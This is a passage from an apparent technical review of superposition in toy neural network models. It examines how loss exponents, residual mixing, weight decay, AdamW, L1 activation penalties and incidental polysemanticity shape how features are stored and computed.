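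## The loss and the task: storing features or computing with them

Almost all the results so far come from models that copy their input and minimize the squared error summed over every output. When features are sparse, most outputs should be zero, so much of this loss penalizes nonzero outputs for absent features.

### Scoring only the target feature

Zephaniah Roe and Rick Goldstein, who worked together in the SPAR mentoring programme for AI safety research, left false activations out of the loss. Their model has no ReLU and squeezes 100 features into two dimensions. Every training input has one target feature t with a value drawn uniformly from [0,1]. Each of the other 99 features is present with probability p, with a value drawn uniformly from [0,0.1]. The loss is the squared error on the target's output alone:

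L = (x'_t − x_t)²

At p = 0.95, nearly all features are present on every input, though most are weak. Roe and Goldstein tested the trained model by feeding in one feature at a time and checking whether that feature's output was the largest. It was for 31 of the 100 features, compared with more than 50 at p = 0. They spent about 30 hours on the work and say they aren't confident in the findings.

The loss formula for linear models shows why this works. With independent features, the bias again removes the averages, and what remains is proportional to

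Σ_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + α Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

where α is the variance of a non-target feature divided by the variance of the target. In the ordinary linear model α is 1, and spreading the features out gives the same loss as keeping m of them and dropping the rest. Any α below 1 breaks the tie in favor of spreading them out. In this experiment α is about 0.011. If the 100 directions are evenly spaced around a circle, the best squared length is 0.65, and the model recovers each target with an R² of 0.65. Keeping two features would give two scores of 1 and 98 scores of 0.

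The small values of the other features are not essential. If they were also uniform on [0,1], α would be 4p − 3p², which is below 1 whenever p is below 1/3.

Neighbouring directions on such a circle are 3.6 degrees apart, so a neighbour's output is 99.8% of the active feature's output. A neighbour whose direction is 0.2% longer therefore gives the larger output. Roe and Goldstein observed this kind of error, which explains why the model identified only some of the features.

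A researcher who had tried almost the same loss at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that the loss makes the task unrealistically easy. A network must also be able to read the stored features with little interference, and the circle produces far too much. If one feature is active with value 1 and all directions have length 1, the squared errors on the other 99 outputs add up to 49. A ReLU would reduce this to 24, which is still much worse than the total error of 1 from a model that always outputs zero.

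Roe and Goldstein defend their loss by comparing it to cross-entropy, which also uses only the probability of the target class. The comparison is only partly right, because the softmax computes that probability from the scores of all classes, so a false activation lowers it. On the evenly spaced circle, the active feature would receive half the probability only once the largest score reached about 400.

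They also concede that selecting one output acts as a hidden nonlinearity. The claim that superposition needs a nonlinearity therefore holds for independent features under a squared error that counts every output. A linear network can store dozens of features in two dimensions if something outside the network selects which output to read, but that selection is part of the decoder. Without that selection, the features aren't in superposition in the useful sense, because the readout can't distinguish present features from absent ones.

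### A hidden ReLU that the model avoids

Elhage and colleagues also tried a version with an activation function in the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In this version, W shows directly which features each neuron responds to. They used 10 features, five neurons and importance 0.75^i. Such small models were hard to optimize, so they trained 1,000 at each sparsity level and showed the one with the lowest loss. As sparsity rose, neurons went from representing one feature each to representing several, and some models contained both kinds of neuron. A feature typically corresponded to a set of neurons.

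The hidden ReLU changes which arrangements of features are possible. A neuron with weights 1 and −1 can't store an antipodal pair, because the second feature alone gives a negative input, which the ReLU sets to zero. Features that share a neuron need weights of the same sign, so they must differ in which other neurons they use. For example, five neurons form ten pairs, so each of ten features could have its own pair. Two features with one neuron in common would then have a positive overlap of 1/2, which the output bias would have to remove.

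The model avoids this restriction whenever it can. If the hidden layer has biases c large enough to keep every neuron's input positive, its ReLU does nothing, and the output becomes

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + Wᵀc + b)

This is the standard toy model with a different output bias. Elhage and colleagues found that training makes the hidden biases positive. When they removed these biases, models with enough features simulated them by averaging over many features. Copying an input doesn't require a nonlinear hidden layer, so the ReLU only makes the task harder. They regard this as a significant weakness of the model.

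### Absolute values

A task that requires the hidden ReLU avoids this problem. Elhage and colleagues chose the absolute value, with features uniform on [−1,1] when present. The encoder and decoder are separate:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y' = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network without superposition needs two neurons per feature to compute its absolute value. With three features and six neurons, the trained network used exactly this solution. The main experiment used 100 features with importance 0.8^i and 40 neurons, enough for separate circuits for only 20 features. When inputs were dense, each neuron represented a single feature. When inputs were sparse enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons.

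At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to respond to only one feature, while other neurons responded to many. Many neurons had one large weight and several small ones, so nearly all of their strongest activations come from one feature, while their weaker activations come from several. Elhage and colleagues point out that researchers had seen the same pattern in language models.

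They also worked out how some of the shared neurons operate, and called the pattern asymmetric superposition. Suppose one neuron handles positive values of feature a and negative values of feature b. With input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and 1, each feature causes a false output of 1 for the other. The network instead learned something like input weights 2 and −1/2 with output weights 1/2 and 2:

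| Active feature | Neuron | Output for a | Output for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 (should be 0) |
| b = −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 (should be 0) | 1 |

Both correct outputs are still 1, but nearly all the interference now affects b. A second neuron, active when a is positive, subtracts a large amount from b's output, making it negative, and the output ReLU then sets it to zero. This also removes b when both features are present, which is rare with sparse inputs. The pattern relies on both the separate decoder and the one-sided output function. Elhage and colleagues found two instances of it in the network they inspected and could not fully explain a few other weights.

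The experiment shows that training can produce shared circuits, but not how much the sharing helps. Elhage and colleagues note that they could not measure this by comparing losses across sparsity levels, because changing the sparsity changes the task. Comparing the trained network's loss with that of a simple network that serves only 20 features, at the same sparsity, would avoid the problem.

### One hundred ReLUs on fifty neurons

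A later model had such a baseline. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. They called the task compressed computation and used it to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Features were again uniform on [−1,1] when present. A fixed random matrix W_E embedded them in a 1,000-dimensional space, which the neurons read from and wrote to. As in a language model, a residual connection carried the embedded input past the neurons and added it to their output, so the target was x + ReLU(x).

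Without superposition, the obvious solution is to give 50 features one neuron each and ignore the other 50. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when present, so the average over all 100 features is 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all features alike. It therefore seemed to compute more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, which is called computation in superposition.

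Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. A thousand dimensions have room for 100 orthogonal directions, but random directions are only nearly orthogonal. Embedding the input and reading it back therefore returns W_E W_Eᵀx instead of x, and the neurons have to make up the difference. The network is equivalent to a plain one with 50 neurons and the target

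y = ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − W_E W_Eᵀ

The matrix M mixes a little of every other feature into each feature's target. Its off-diagonal entries are typically about 0.03 in size, but each target has 99 of them.

### Testing whether the mixing matters

The most direct test is to remove the suspect term, M. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. The advantage returned when they replaced M with random numbers of similar size, so it did not depend on any special property of the embedding. They also varied the size of the random entries from 0 to 0.08, and the loss fell until the entries reached about 0.03, then rose. Adding unrelated terms to the target should not have increased the advantage if it came from computing the 100 ReLUs.

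The original interpretation could still hold if mixing only helps training find a good solution that would also work without it. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by training a network with mixing, then continuing its training on the clean target. The loss immediately returned to the baseline's level.

A short calculation explains these results. The network's 100 outputs are fixed linear combinations of 50 neuron activations, so they always lie in a 50-dimensional subspace. Under a squared error, the best the network can do is to match the target along the 50 directions in which the target is largest on average. The clean target varies equally in all directions, so the loss, averaged over features and divided by the firing probability, cannot fall below

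0.083 − p/32

whatever the neurons compute. For sparse inputs this is practically the baseline's loss. No starting point could therefore have rescued the old solution. The fine-tuning test is still useful for models where no such limit is known.

Mixing makes the target larger in some directions than in others, so a network can lower its loss by matching the larger ones. For a random symmetric M with entries of about 0.03, the limit falls to roughly 0.055, slightly below the trained network's loss of about 0.06. Bhagat and colleagues also found that the trained neurons read and wrote mostly along the 50 directions with the largest eigenvalues of M, which is consistent with this.

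Shi and colleagues note that the experiments were single runs without error bars. The limit makes the main conclusion much more certain than single runs could, but doesn't explain the trained weights in detail. Bhagat and colleagues built a network by hand, factoring M into two matrices, one with no negative entries. This network also beat the baseline, but its loss was higher than the trained network's and its weights were less sparse.

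Baselines can also be too weak. With dense inputs, networks beat the 50-feature baseline even without mixing. Bhagat and colleagues matched the networks' performance by adding a constant offset to the baseline's outputs for the features it ignores. The networks have no biases, so they produce this offset by averaging over other features, as the ReLU-hidden-layer model did.

### Raising the exponent of the loss

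Lucius Bushnaq, who co-authored the original model, suggested a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried this by replacing the square of each error with its fourth power. They first removed the residual connection, then trained 50 neurons on the clean target for 100 features at p = 0.02.

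They first measured each feature's error on inputs where that feature is positive. Under squared error, the network learned half the features and ignored the rest. The coefficient of variation of the errors (their standard deviation divided by their mean) was 0.999, and it would be exactly 1 if half the features had no error and the other half had equal errors. With loss exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, the coefficient was between 0.028 and 0.046, so the network handled all features about equally well. The coefficient varied by at most 0.003 between random seeds.

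Similar errors across all features are not enough to establish superposition. The original network with mixing also treated all features alike, and so would a network that ignored them all, so the total loss has to be compared with baselines too. The loss of the network that serves 50 features was 28 times that of the fourth-power network, and still 26 times with the best offset added. A random network's loss was 56 times that of the fourth-power network.

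An idealised calculation shows why the exponent 2 is the dividing line. Suppose one feature is active with value 1, and each feature's own output has slope g, meaning that an input of 1 gives an output of g. With twice as many features as neurons, the limit on interference described in the section on tied weights means that the squared errors on the other 99 outputs add up to at least g² on average. If they are spread evenly, the loss with exponent q is

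(1 − g)^q + 99 (g/√99)^q

Serving half the features perfectly and ignoring the other half gives an average loss of 1/2 for every q.

| Exponent q | Half served, half ignored | Evenly shared, best slope | Best slope g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0056 | 0.82 |

At q = 2 the two solutions tie, as they did in the linear model. Above 2, one large error adds more to the loss than many small ones with the same total square, so sharing has the lower loss. The predicted slope for the fourth power is close to the average slope of 0.81 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured. The predicted advantage is 89-fold, while the measured one is 28-fold, probably because real codes spread interference less evenly and two features are active on a typical input.

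The shared solution is therefore better only by a measure other than total squared error. The 50-dimensional limit applies to every network of this form, so the fourth-power network can't have a noticeably lower total squared error than the one that ignores half the features, and in the idealised case its error is about 40% higher. Whether the higher error is acceptable depends on how the outputs are used. A later threshold could remove many small errors, but it couldn't restore a feature that the network ignored.

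The tie at exponent 2 also shows that squared error didn't fail here because the network had to compute. The absolute-value network used squared error and still shared its neurons among more features than separate circuits could serve. Its output passes through a ReLU, so it has no equivalent of the 50-dimensional limit, and negative interference adds nothing to the loss. The compressed-computation network has a linear output, so its need for a higher exponent is probably an artifact of that output function. Adding an output ReLU and a bias while keeping the squared error would test this.

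### The code in the trained network

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the fourth-power network operates. Its encoder weights fall into two separate groups, one around 0.34 and one around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to between five and seven neurons, which act as its codeword, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. When a feature is positive, the neurons in its codeword become active, and the small negative weights keep the others off.

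The decoder is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing it, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. Since the codewords overlap little, the pseudoinverse is close to a scaled transpose of the encoder. The decoder therefore ended up nearly tied to the encoder, although the architecture did not require it. A network trained from the start with its decoder fixed to a scaled pseudoinverse had only 1.05 times the loss of the network with a separately trained decoder.

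Two interventions support this account. In the first, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produces and placed them on the codeword neurons of another. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the decoder's largest output then belonged to the second feature. In the second intervention, they rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers: one for all large encoder weights, one for all small ones, and a scale for the decoder. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the original.

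The particular codewords matter little. Random codewords with five neurons per feature gave 1.90 times the trained network's loss. Giving every neuron the same number of features and reducing the overlaps between codewords lowered the ratio to 1.12. Most of the remaining gap comes from variation among the large weights, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim can only partly explain. Neurons that serve more features have smaller weights, but the best weights also vary in codes where every neuron serves the same number of features.

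Once the residual connection was removed, networks with and without the random embedding learned the same kind of code, with nearly identical measurements. In a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the errors were again spread fairly evenly (coefficient of variation 0.06), but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether this network used the same code.

Borobia and colleagues provide separate evidence that the exponent determines whether a readable shared code forms. They trained 400 small networks with 50 to 400 neurons and asked how many features can be active at once before a linear readout and a threshold can no longer detect some feature's presence. This is a worst-case limit for features that are either 0 or 1.

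| Encoder (two features per neuron) | Limit with 50 neurons | Limit with 400 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with squared error | none | 1 |
| Random, untrained | 3 | 8 |
| Trained with fourth power | 4 | 10 |

The difference between the two losses is large, but much of the shared code's readability is already present in the untrained encoder. Random directions also come within 2% of the lowest possible interference under a linear readout, so near-minimal interference isn't evidence of learning. Training raises the limit by one or two features, and its relative advantage shrinks as the network gets wider. Borobia and colleagues used the same number of training steps at every width, so the widest networks may have had too little training.

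Their controls also show that the improvement comes from training the encoder. With 100 neurons, the limit stayed at 4 when they froze a random encoder and trained only the decoder, but reached 6 when they trained both.

### How much of this is computing

By a simple count, the fourth-power network computes 100 nonlinear functions with 50 nonlinear units, but the functions are very easy. Each neuron applies a ReLU to its input, and the large encoder weights are all positive, so a single positive feature passes through its codeword and a negative one is mostly blocked. A network that only had to store the positive part of each feature could use the same code.

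*Compressed Computation* (2025) makes a similar objection to the 2022 models, describing their computation as largely trivial and their setups as focused on representation. It trains a toy model to compute the logical AND of pairs of binary features, so each output depends on two inputs and copying alone isn't enough.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* gives a hand-built solution to this task. As Shi and colleagues explain it, each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it activates only when at least two of those inputs are present. To read the AND of two features, the decoder averages the neurons connected to both. The trained ReLU network also spreads each feature over a sparse set of shared neurons, but it doesn't combine features.

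Computing with features is also harder than storing them. The number of sparse features that m dimensions can store grows exponentially with m. But Shi and colleagues report that if a network of fixed depth and precision must be able to compute any chosen list of pairwise ANDs, it can have at most on the order of m²/log m outputs. This bound applies to an architecture that must handle every such list, so a network for one particular function may need far fewer neurons.

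Even in a network with random weights, a suitable linear readout can recover all pairwise ANDs, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m. Finding a function in the activations therefore doesn't show that the network learned it or uses it. Shi and colleagues suggest training on several tasks with several loss exponents and measuring the error on each feature. That experiment should also vary the output function, because the tie at exponent 2 depends on it.

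## Weight decay and other penalties

The losses so far measure only errors in the output. Training often adds a penalty on the weights or activations, which can change how many features a model stores even if the data and the task stay the same. Weight decay is the most common such penalty.

### What it costs to store a feature

The simplest kind of weight decay is an L2 penalty, which adds λ Σ_i ‖W_i‖² to the loss. The squared length ‖W_i‖² is close to 1 for stored features and close to 0 for dropped ones, so each stored feature adds roughly λ to the penalty.

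Take a feature that has a dimension to itself, with squared length s = ‖W_i‖² and no bias. The output is s times the input, so the feature's error and its penalty add up to

I p (1 − s)²/3 + λs

This is smallest at

s = 1 − 3λ/(2Ip)

or at s = 0 if that number is negative. The model therefore stores the feature only if Ip is greater than 3λ/2. Above this threshold the penalty shortens the feature's direction, and below it the direction vanishes. With λ = 0.01 and importance 1, the best lengths are:

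| Firing probability p | Squared length | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.015 or less | 0 | 0 |

For other distributions of values, the model stores the feature as long as λ is less than twice the loss from dropping it. Guo and colleagues give that loss as p(v̄² + σ_v²) − p²v̄² for a feature of importance 1, where v̄ and σ_v² are the mean and variance of its values when it is present.

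Without a penalty on the weights, a model can lower its loss by storing a feature opposite an equally important one, no matter how rare the feature is. With weight decay, some features are too rare to be worth storing even when a dimension is empty, because the benefit of storing a feature shrinks as the feature gets rarer but the penalty does not.

### Decay does not single out overlapping features

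It would be natural to expect decay to remove superposition first and leave features with their own dimensions alone. In the simplest case it does not. Suppose all features are equally frequent and have importance 1, the biases are zero, and only one feature is active at a time. Apart from a constant, the loss with the penalty is

(p/3) [ −2κ Σ_i ‖W_i‖² + Σ_i ‖W_i‖⁴ + Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(W_i·W_j)² ], with κ = 1 − 3λ/(2p)

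Without a penalty, κ is 1. The first sum contains second powers of the weights and the other two contain fourth powers, so if every direction is shortened to √κ times its length, the whole bracket becomes κ² times its value without the penalty. The best arrangement with the penalty is therefore the best one without it, with every direction shortened by the same factor. A pentagon keeps its shape as λ grows, until all five directions shrink to zero at λ = 2p/3.

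This case also shows that the share of directions longer than 1/2 can miss features the model still represents. As the pentagon shrinks, this share falls from 1 to 0 once λ passes about 70% of the threshold, although all five features remain in the same arrangement. Each D_i stays at 2/5 and the participation ratio r stays at 5.

Weight decay can reduce the number of stored features gradually if they differ in frequency or importance, because they then reach their thresholds at different values of λ. Features that share a dimension are also slightly easier to remove, because collisions reduce the benefit of storing them. At p = 0.1, storing a feature in an empty dimension lowers the loss by 0.031, while placing it opposite another feature lowers it by 0.028.

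The effect of interference is larger when many features are active at once. Adding λ for each stored feature to the approximate loss that Guo and colleagues derived for this case, and keeping the lengths at 1, changes the best number of stored features to

r = (1 − 3λ/(4p)) · m/(p log(1/p))

or n, if that is smaller. A penalty of λ = p/3 then removes about a quarter of the stored features in a narrow model, even though all of them are equally frequent. It also raises the width at which the model can store everything by about a third.

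### Decay inside and outside the loss

With plain gradient descent, it makes no difference whether the penalty is part of the loss or a separate step that multiplies all weights by a number slightly below 1. With Adam it does. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, and if the penalty is part of the loss, Adam rescales the penalty's gradient too. AdamW, a variant of Adam, applies the decay separately:

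W_i ← W_i − ηγW_i

where η is the learning rate and γ the decay strength. The usual Adam step comes on top of this.

Under AdamW, a weight stops changing when the rescaled gradient balances γ times the weight. Multiplying the reconstruction loss by 10 makes an L2 penalty ten times weaker relative to the loss, but leaves the effect of γ almost unchanged. The threshold above therefore can't be converted into a value of γ, and an AdamW decay of 0.1 in one paper may be much stronger or weaker than an L2 penalty of 0.1 in another.

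### A sweep from strong to weak superposition

Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition directly by varying the weight decay γ in AdamW, trying ten values from −1 to 1. Their models had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. On average, one feature was active per input, and active values were uniform on [0,2]. Firing probabilities followed the power law described earlier, with an exponent α between 0 and 2.

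With strong positive decay, the share of directions longer than 1/2 was about m/n, so the models stored roughly as many features as they had dimensions. At the other end of the decay range, the share was close to 1. This pattern held across the range of α, so decay controlled the number of stored features whether feature frequencies were equal or very uneven.

The calculation for an L2 penalty doesn't fully explain this result. It predicts that equally frequent features shrink together when they occur one at a time. But at γ = 0.55, the directions in the trained models had lengths close to either 0 or 1, even when all features were equally frequent. Collisions may explain part of the difference, and Adam's rescaling probably explains some of it. A feature with its own dimension causes almost no error, so its gradients are tiny. Adam scales them up, so even a slight shortfall in the feature's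 length produces a strong pull back towards 1. Interference makes the gradients of a shared feature fluctuate, so the consistent pull on it is weaker after rescaling. Decay would then remove shared features first, and the interference would fall with each one it removed. No one seems to have tested this by repeating the sweep with the penalty inside the loss.

Too much decay also removes features that would fit without overlap. Liu and colleagues compared each trained model with an ideal one that stores the m most frequent features at right angles and drops the rest. Models with γ near 0.5 came closest. Weaker decay could leave some superposition, and stronger decay removed too many features. When α was above 1 and γ was close to 1, models could store fewer than m features, and sometimes the number stored did not grow with m at all. An L2 penalty would have a similar effect, because its threshold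 depends on a feature's frequency and importance but not on the layer's width.

### How the loss falls with width

Liu and colleagues wanted to control superposition to explain why larger models have lower losses. In a second set of experiments, they used 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, with γ = −1 for strong superposition and γ = 0.1 for weak superposition. At the same width, models with stronger superposition had lower losses.

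With weak superposition, nearly all of the loss comes from dropped features. If feature values are uniform on [0,2], the loss is about 4/3 times the sum of the dropped features' firing probabilities. If firing probabilities follow a power law with exponent α above 1, the sum over all features beyond the first m is roughly proportional to m^−(α−1). If they decline in some other way, such as exponentially or linearly, the loss doesn't follow a power law.

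With strong superposition, every direction has substantial length, and the loss comes mainly from overlaps. The typical squared overlap between well-spread directions in m dimensions is about 1/m, so the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m. The measured exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for exponential, power-law and linear frequencies.

| | Weak superposition | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
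| Features longer than 1/2 | About m | Nearly all |
| Main source of loss | Dropped features | Overlaps |
| Loss proportional to | m^−(α−1), for α above 1 | m^−1 for α up to 1.5, then m^−2(α−1) |
| Doubling the width at α = 1.2 | Lowers the loss by 13% | Halves the loss |

Liu and colleagues observed the rule for strong superposition in their models and explained its two extremes, but did not derive it from an exact solution. The columns still differ widely. A weight decay setting that someone might leave at its default can change both how many features a toy model stores and how much the model gains from extra width.

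### Negative decay

Ordinary decay with a negative coefficient would make weights grow without limit. Liu and colleagues used a different rule for negative γ:

W_i ← W_i − ηγW_i(1/‖W_i‖ − 1)

This step changes the length ‖W_i‖ of each feature's direction by η|γ|(1 − ‖W_i‖), pulling every length towards 1. It is equivalent to adding a penalty on (‖W_i‖ − 1)².

This pull doesn't depend on the data, so it acts as strongly on a feature that almost never occurs as on the most frequent one. Over the 20,000 training steps of the smaller models, the learning rates add up to about 100. Acting alone, even the weakest negative setting, γ = −0.11, would therefore shrink any difference from length 1 by a factor of tens of thousands. When nearly all features are stored under negative γ, the experimenters have imposed that outcome, so it isn't evidence that the reconstruction loss favors storing everything.

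A feature with a length near 1 may still be impossible to recover. In the models with negative γ, the lengths formed two groups, one slightly above 1 and one slightly below. The longer features were more frequent, and their overlaps with one another were close to the theoretical minimum. There were about m²/2 of them, or all n if that was smaller. With 10 dimensions, that is about 50 of 1,000 features. The other features had larger overlaps, and in some models their mean squared overlap was close to 1, so many of them lay along almost the same line. A decoder can't separate such features, so they resemble McGrath's confused features more than features arranged in a pentagon.

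Even so, 50 features in 10 dimensions is a good deal of superposition. The results on how the loss falls with width are also still useful as descriptions of models in which every feature is forced to have a direction of substantial length. They don't show whether other models reach the same state without being forced to.

### Without any decay

The ten values of γ in the sweep were evenly spaced from −1 to 1, so the closest to zero were −0.11 and 0.11. The sweep therefore leaves out γ = 0, where only the reconstruction loss acts on the weights. Guo and colleagues trained the same kind of model without decay, though at a larger size and with more features active at once.

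| | Liu and colleagues, smaller models | Guo and colleagues, main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Active per input, on average | 1 | 50 |
| Optimizer | Modified AdamW | Adam |
| Decay | γ from −1 to 1, but not 0 | None |
| Training steps | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Inputs per step | 2,048 | 10,000 |

The models without decay stored more than m features at every width, but below a critical width of about 350 they dropped some features (see the section on feature statistics). Training for up to 50,000 steps did not change the results, and repeating several settings with ten random seeds gave nearly identical shares of stored features.

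Superposition therefore requires neither weight decay nor a pull towards unit length. As a small example, an independent programmer reproduced the pentagon without weight decay. The reconstruction loss produces superposition, and how complete it is depends on the width and the data.

Without the pull (γ = 0), Liu and colleagues' models would probably still have stored nearly all of a set of equally frequent features. With 1,000 such features and one active on average, the formula for the critical width, which is only a rough guide, gives log 1,000, or about 7 dimensions, and their narrowest model had 10. When frequencies are very uneven, the critical width is higher, and the pull probably preserves rare features that training on the reconstruction loss alone would drop.

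In the standard model with independent features, weight decay mainly affects the amount of superposition. In untied models it also balances the encoder against the decoder, and with correlated features it can restore clusters that a wider layer would weaken. Researchers who compare two toy models should therefore check that both used the same decay, and whether it was a term in the loss or applied separately by the optimizer.

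### A penalty on the activations

An L1 penalty on the hidden layer adds λ‖h‖₁ to the loss, where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. Elhage and colleagues report that this easily removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss. They interpret the penalty as removing features below a certain importance, especially features that do not line up with a single neuron.

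A calculation for one feature shows why alignment matters. If a feature has a neuron to itself, with weight w and no bias, its average error and penalty are

p [ I(1 − w²)²/3 + λw/2 ]

The firing probability multiplies both the error and the penalty, because an absent feature causes neither. Storing the feature therefore lowers the total only if its importance is above about 1.4λ, regardless of how often it fires. At that threshold the best weight is still 0.82, so the weight drops abruptly to zero as λ rises further, whereas an L2 penalty shrinks it smoothly to zero.

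Spreading a feature's direction evenly over k neurons, instead of aligning it with one, leaves its length unchanged but makes its L1 penalty √k times as large. The feature must then be √k times as important for the model to represent it. The L1 penalty therefore favors the neuron axes in a model where any rotation of the hidden layer would otherwise give the same loss. The two penalties also remove different features. Weight decay removes rare or unimportant ones, while L1 on activations removes those that are unimportant or poorly aligned with the neuron axes.

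However, the penalty does not discourage every kind of overlap. Two features can share one neuron as an antipodal pair, with weights 1 and −1. The penalty is then the same as with separate neurons when only one feature is active, and smaller when both are, because their contributions partly cancel. For sparse features of importance 1, this reduction outweighs the error from collisions once λ exceeds about 0.6. Between that value and about 0.73, where the model would drop the features altogether, sharing a neuron gives a lower total loss even if there are spare neurons. The penalty removes superposition only if it makes enough features too unimportant to store, which depends on how their importances are distributed.

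Elhage and colleagues also suggest that a weak L1 penalty could reduce superposition while barely raising the loss, because a small change in the amount of superposition should have no first-order effect at the lowest loss. This argument works if the amount can vary smoothly. It applies less well to antipodal pairs, which stay the best arrangement over a wide range of conditions, so a weak penalty might leave the number of stored features unchanged.

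*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found a trade-off when using L1 regularization in a related toy model. Regularization that was too strong harmed performance on the task, and regularization that was too weak left more polysemantic neurons. A model without the penalty, but with biases that were negative on average at the start of training, reached a lower loss than the best model with L1 and had comparably few polysemantic neurons, so reducing polysemanticity did not always require a higher loss, at least in that toy model.

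### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

An L1 penalty can also create polysemantic neurons in a layer that has enough neurons for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. They argue that it arises when the random starting weights happen to assign two features to the same neuron and training then strengthens the overlap.

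The blog post *Incidental polysemanticity* gives the mechanism for a tied autoencoder with a ReLU output, no biases and at least as many neurons as features. Every input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. The weights start as small random numbers, and the loss is

L = Σ_i [ (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i·W_j)² + λ‖W_i‖₁ ]

The first term pushes each weight up in proportion to its current size, and the L1 term pushes it down by a constant amount. Leaving out a constant factor, a weight grows if its absolute value is above

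θ = λ/(1 − ‖W_i‖²)

and shrinks if it is below. Suppose λ is 0.05 and a feature has weights of 0.75 and 0.6 on two neurons. Its squared length is 0.92, so θ is about 0.65. The larger weight grows and the smaller one shrinks. As the squared length approaches 1, θ rises and eliminates larger and larger weights, until each feature is left with one neuron. This is usually the neuron on which it happened to have the largest weight at the start.

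Two features can end up with weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of the weights soon drops to zero. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the negative overlap, so nothing separates the features and the neuron continues to represent both.

The expected number of such neurons follows from counting pairs. With n features and m neurons, two given features have the same largest neuron with probability 1/m, and their signs differ half the time. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so about n²/(4m) neurons should end up with two features. The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the counts followed this rule fairly closely:

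| Neurons | Predicted neurons with two features |
|---|---|
| 256 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 4 |

Even with 16 times as many neurons as features, a few neurons remain polysemantic. The predicted number of these neurons falls below one only with more than about 16,000 neurons in total.

These pairs look exactly like the antipodal pairs in a crowded model. Each feature has D_i = 1/2, and a ReLU decoder can read both. The difference shows up only across the whole layer. With 256 features and 256 neurons, about 64 neurons hold two features, 128 hold one and 64 hold none. The D_i therefore add up to about 192, whereas they would add up to 256 in a crowded model that used all its dimensions. One question in the post is whether an experimenter can tell incidental polysemanticity from the kind caused by a lack of room using the trained weights alone. In a toy model this is possible because the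 experimenter knows all the features. In a real network, a dimension that appears unused might hold features that nobody has found.

### How far the result depends on its setup

The choice of data matters a great deal here because every input contains exactly one feature. Two features that share a neuron are never active together, so the reconstruction loss is zero whether or not features share neurons. A reader of the post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but that the effect of co-occurrence would be worth measuring.

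If two features that share a neuron co-occur, separating them would improve reconstruction, but the L1 penalty could prevent this late in training. To move to an unused neuron, a feature must develop a weight there, starting from zero. For a small weight w, the penalty is proportional to w, while the improvement in reconstruction is only proportional to w². The first small step therefore always increases the total loss, however often the features co-occur. Early in training, while each feature still has substantial weights on several neurons, co-occurrence could still prevent pairs from forming.

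Without the L1 penalty, the same data would not produce neurons with one feature each. Any set of unit-length directions with no positive overlaps would give zero loss in any rotation, so the count of shared neurons is meaningful in this model only because of the penalty. The post acknowledges that L1 regularization on activations is uncommon in modern networks and isn't the main reason their neuron axes are special. It suggests testing hidden activation functions and layer normalization as alternative causes.

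Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also lead to incidental polysemanticity, which makes the effect less dependent on L1. The type of noise must matter, though. Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron has the same distribution after any rotation, so it can't align features with neurons in a layer without an activation function. If the output is linear, this noise adds σ²‖W_i‖² to feature i's error, where σ² is the noise variance, which is the same as an L2 penalty. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, does distinguish the neuron axes. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) argue that dropout favors redundant, polysemantic codes, though they tested this on other networks.

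Penalties can therefore affect superposition and polysemanticity in opposite directions. Weight decay changes the amount of superposition and, if strong enough, removes it. L1 on activations can also remove superposition, but in a layer with spare neurons it can leave pairs of features stuck sharing a neuron. Widening the layer to one neuron per feature gives every feature enough room but wouldn't separate these pairs. The post proposes copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training, in the hope that each copy ends up with one of the two features.

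## Optimizer, starting weights and training data

Two training runs with the same loss function and penalties can end with different weights, because the result also depends on the random starting weights, the optimizer and the number of steps. A trained model may therefore not contain the arrangement that is best in theory.

### The best solution and the one training reaches

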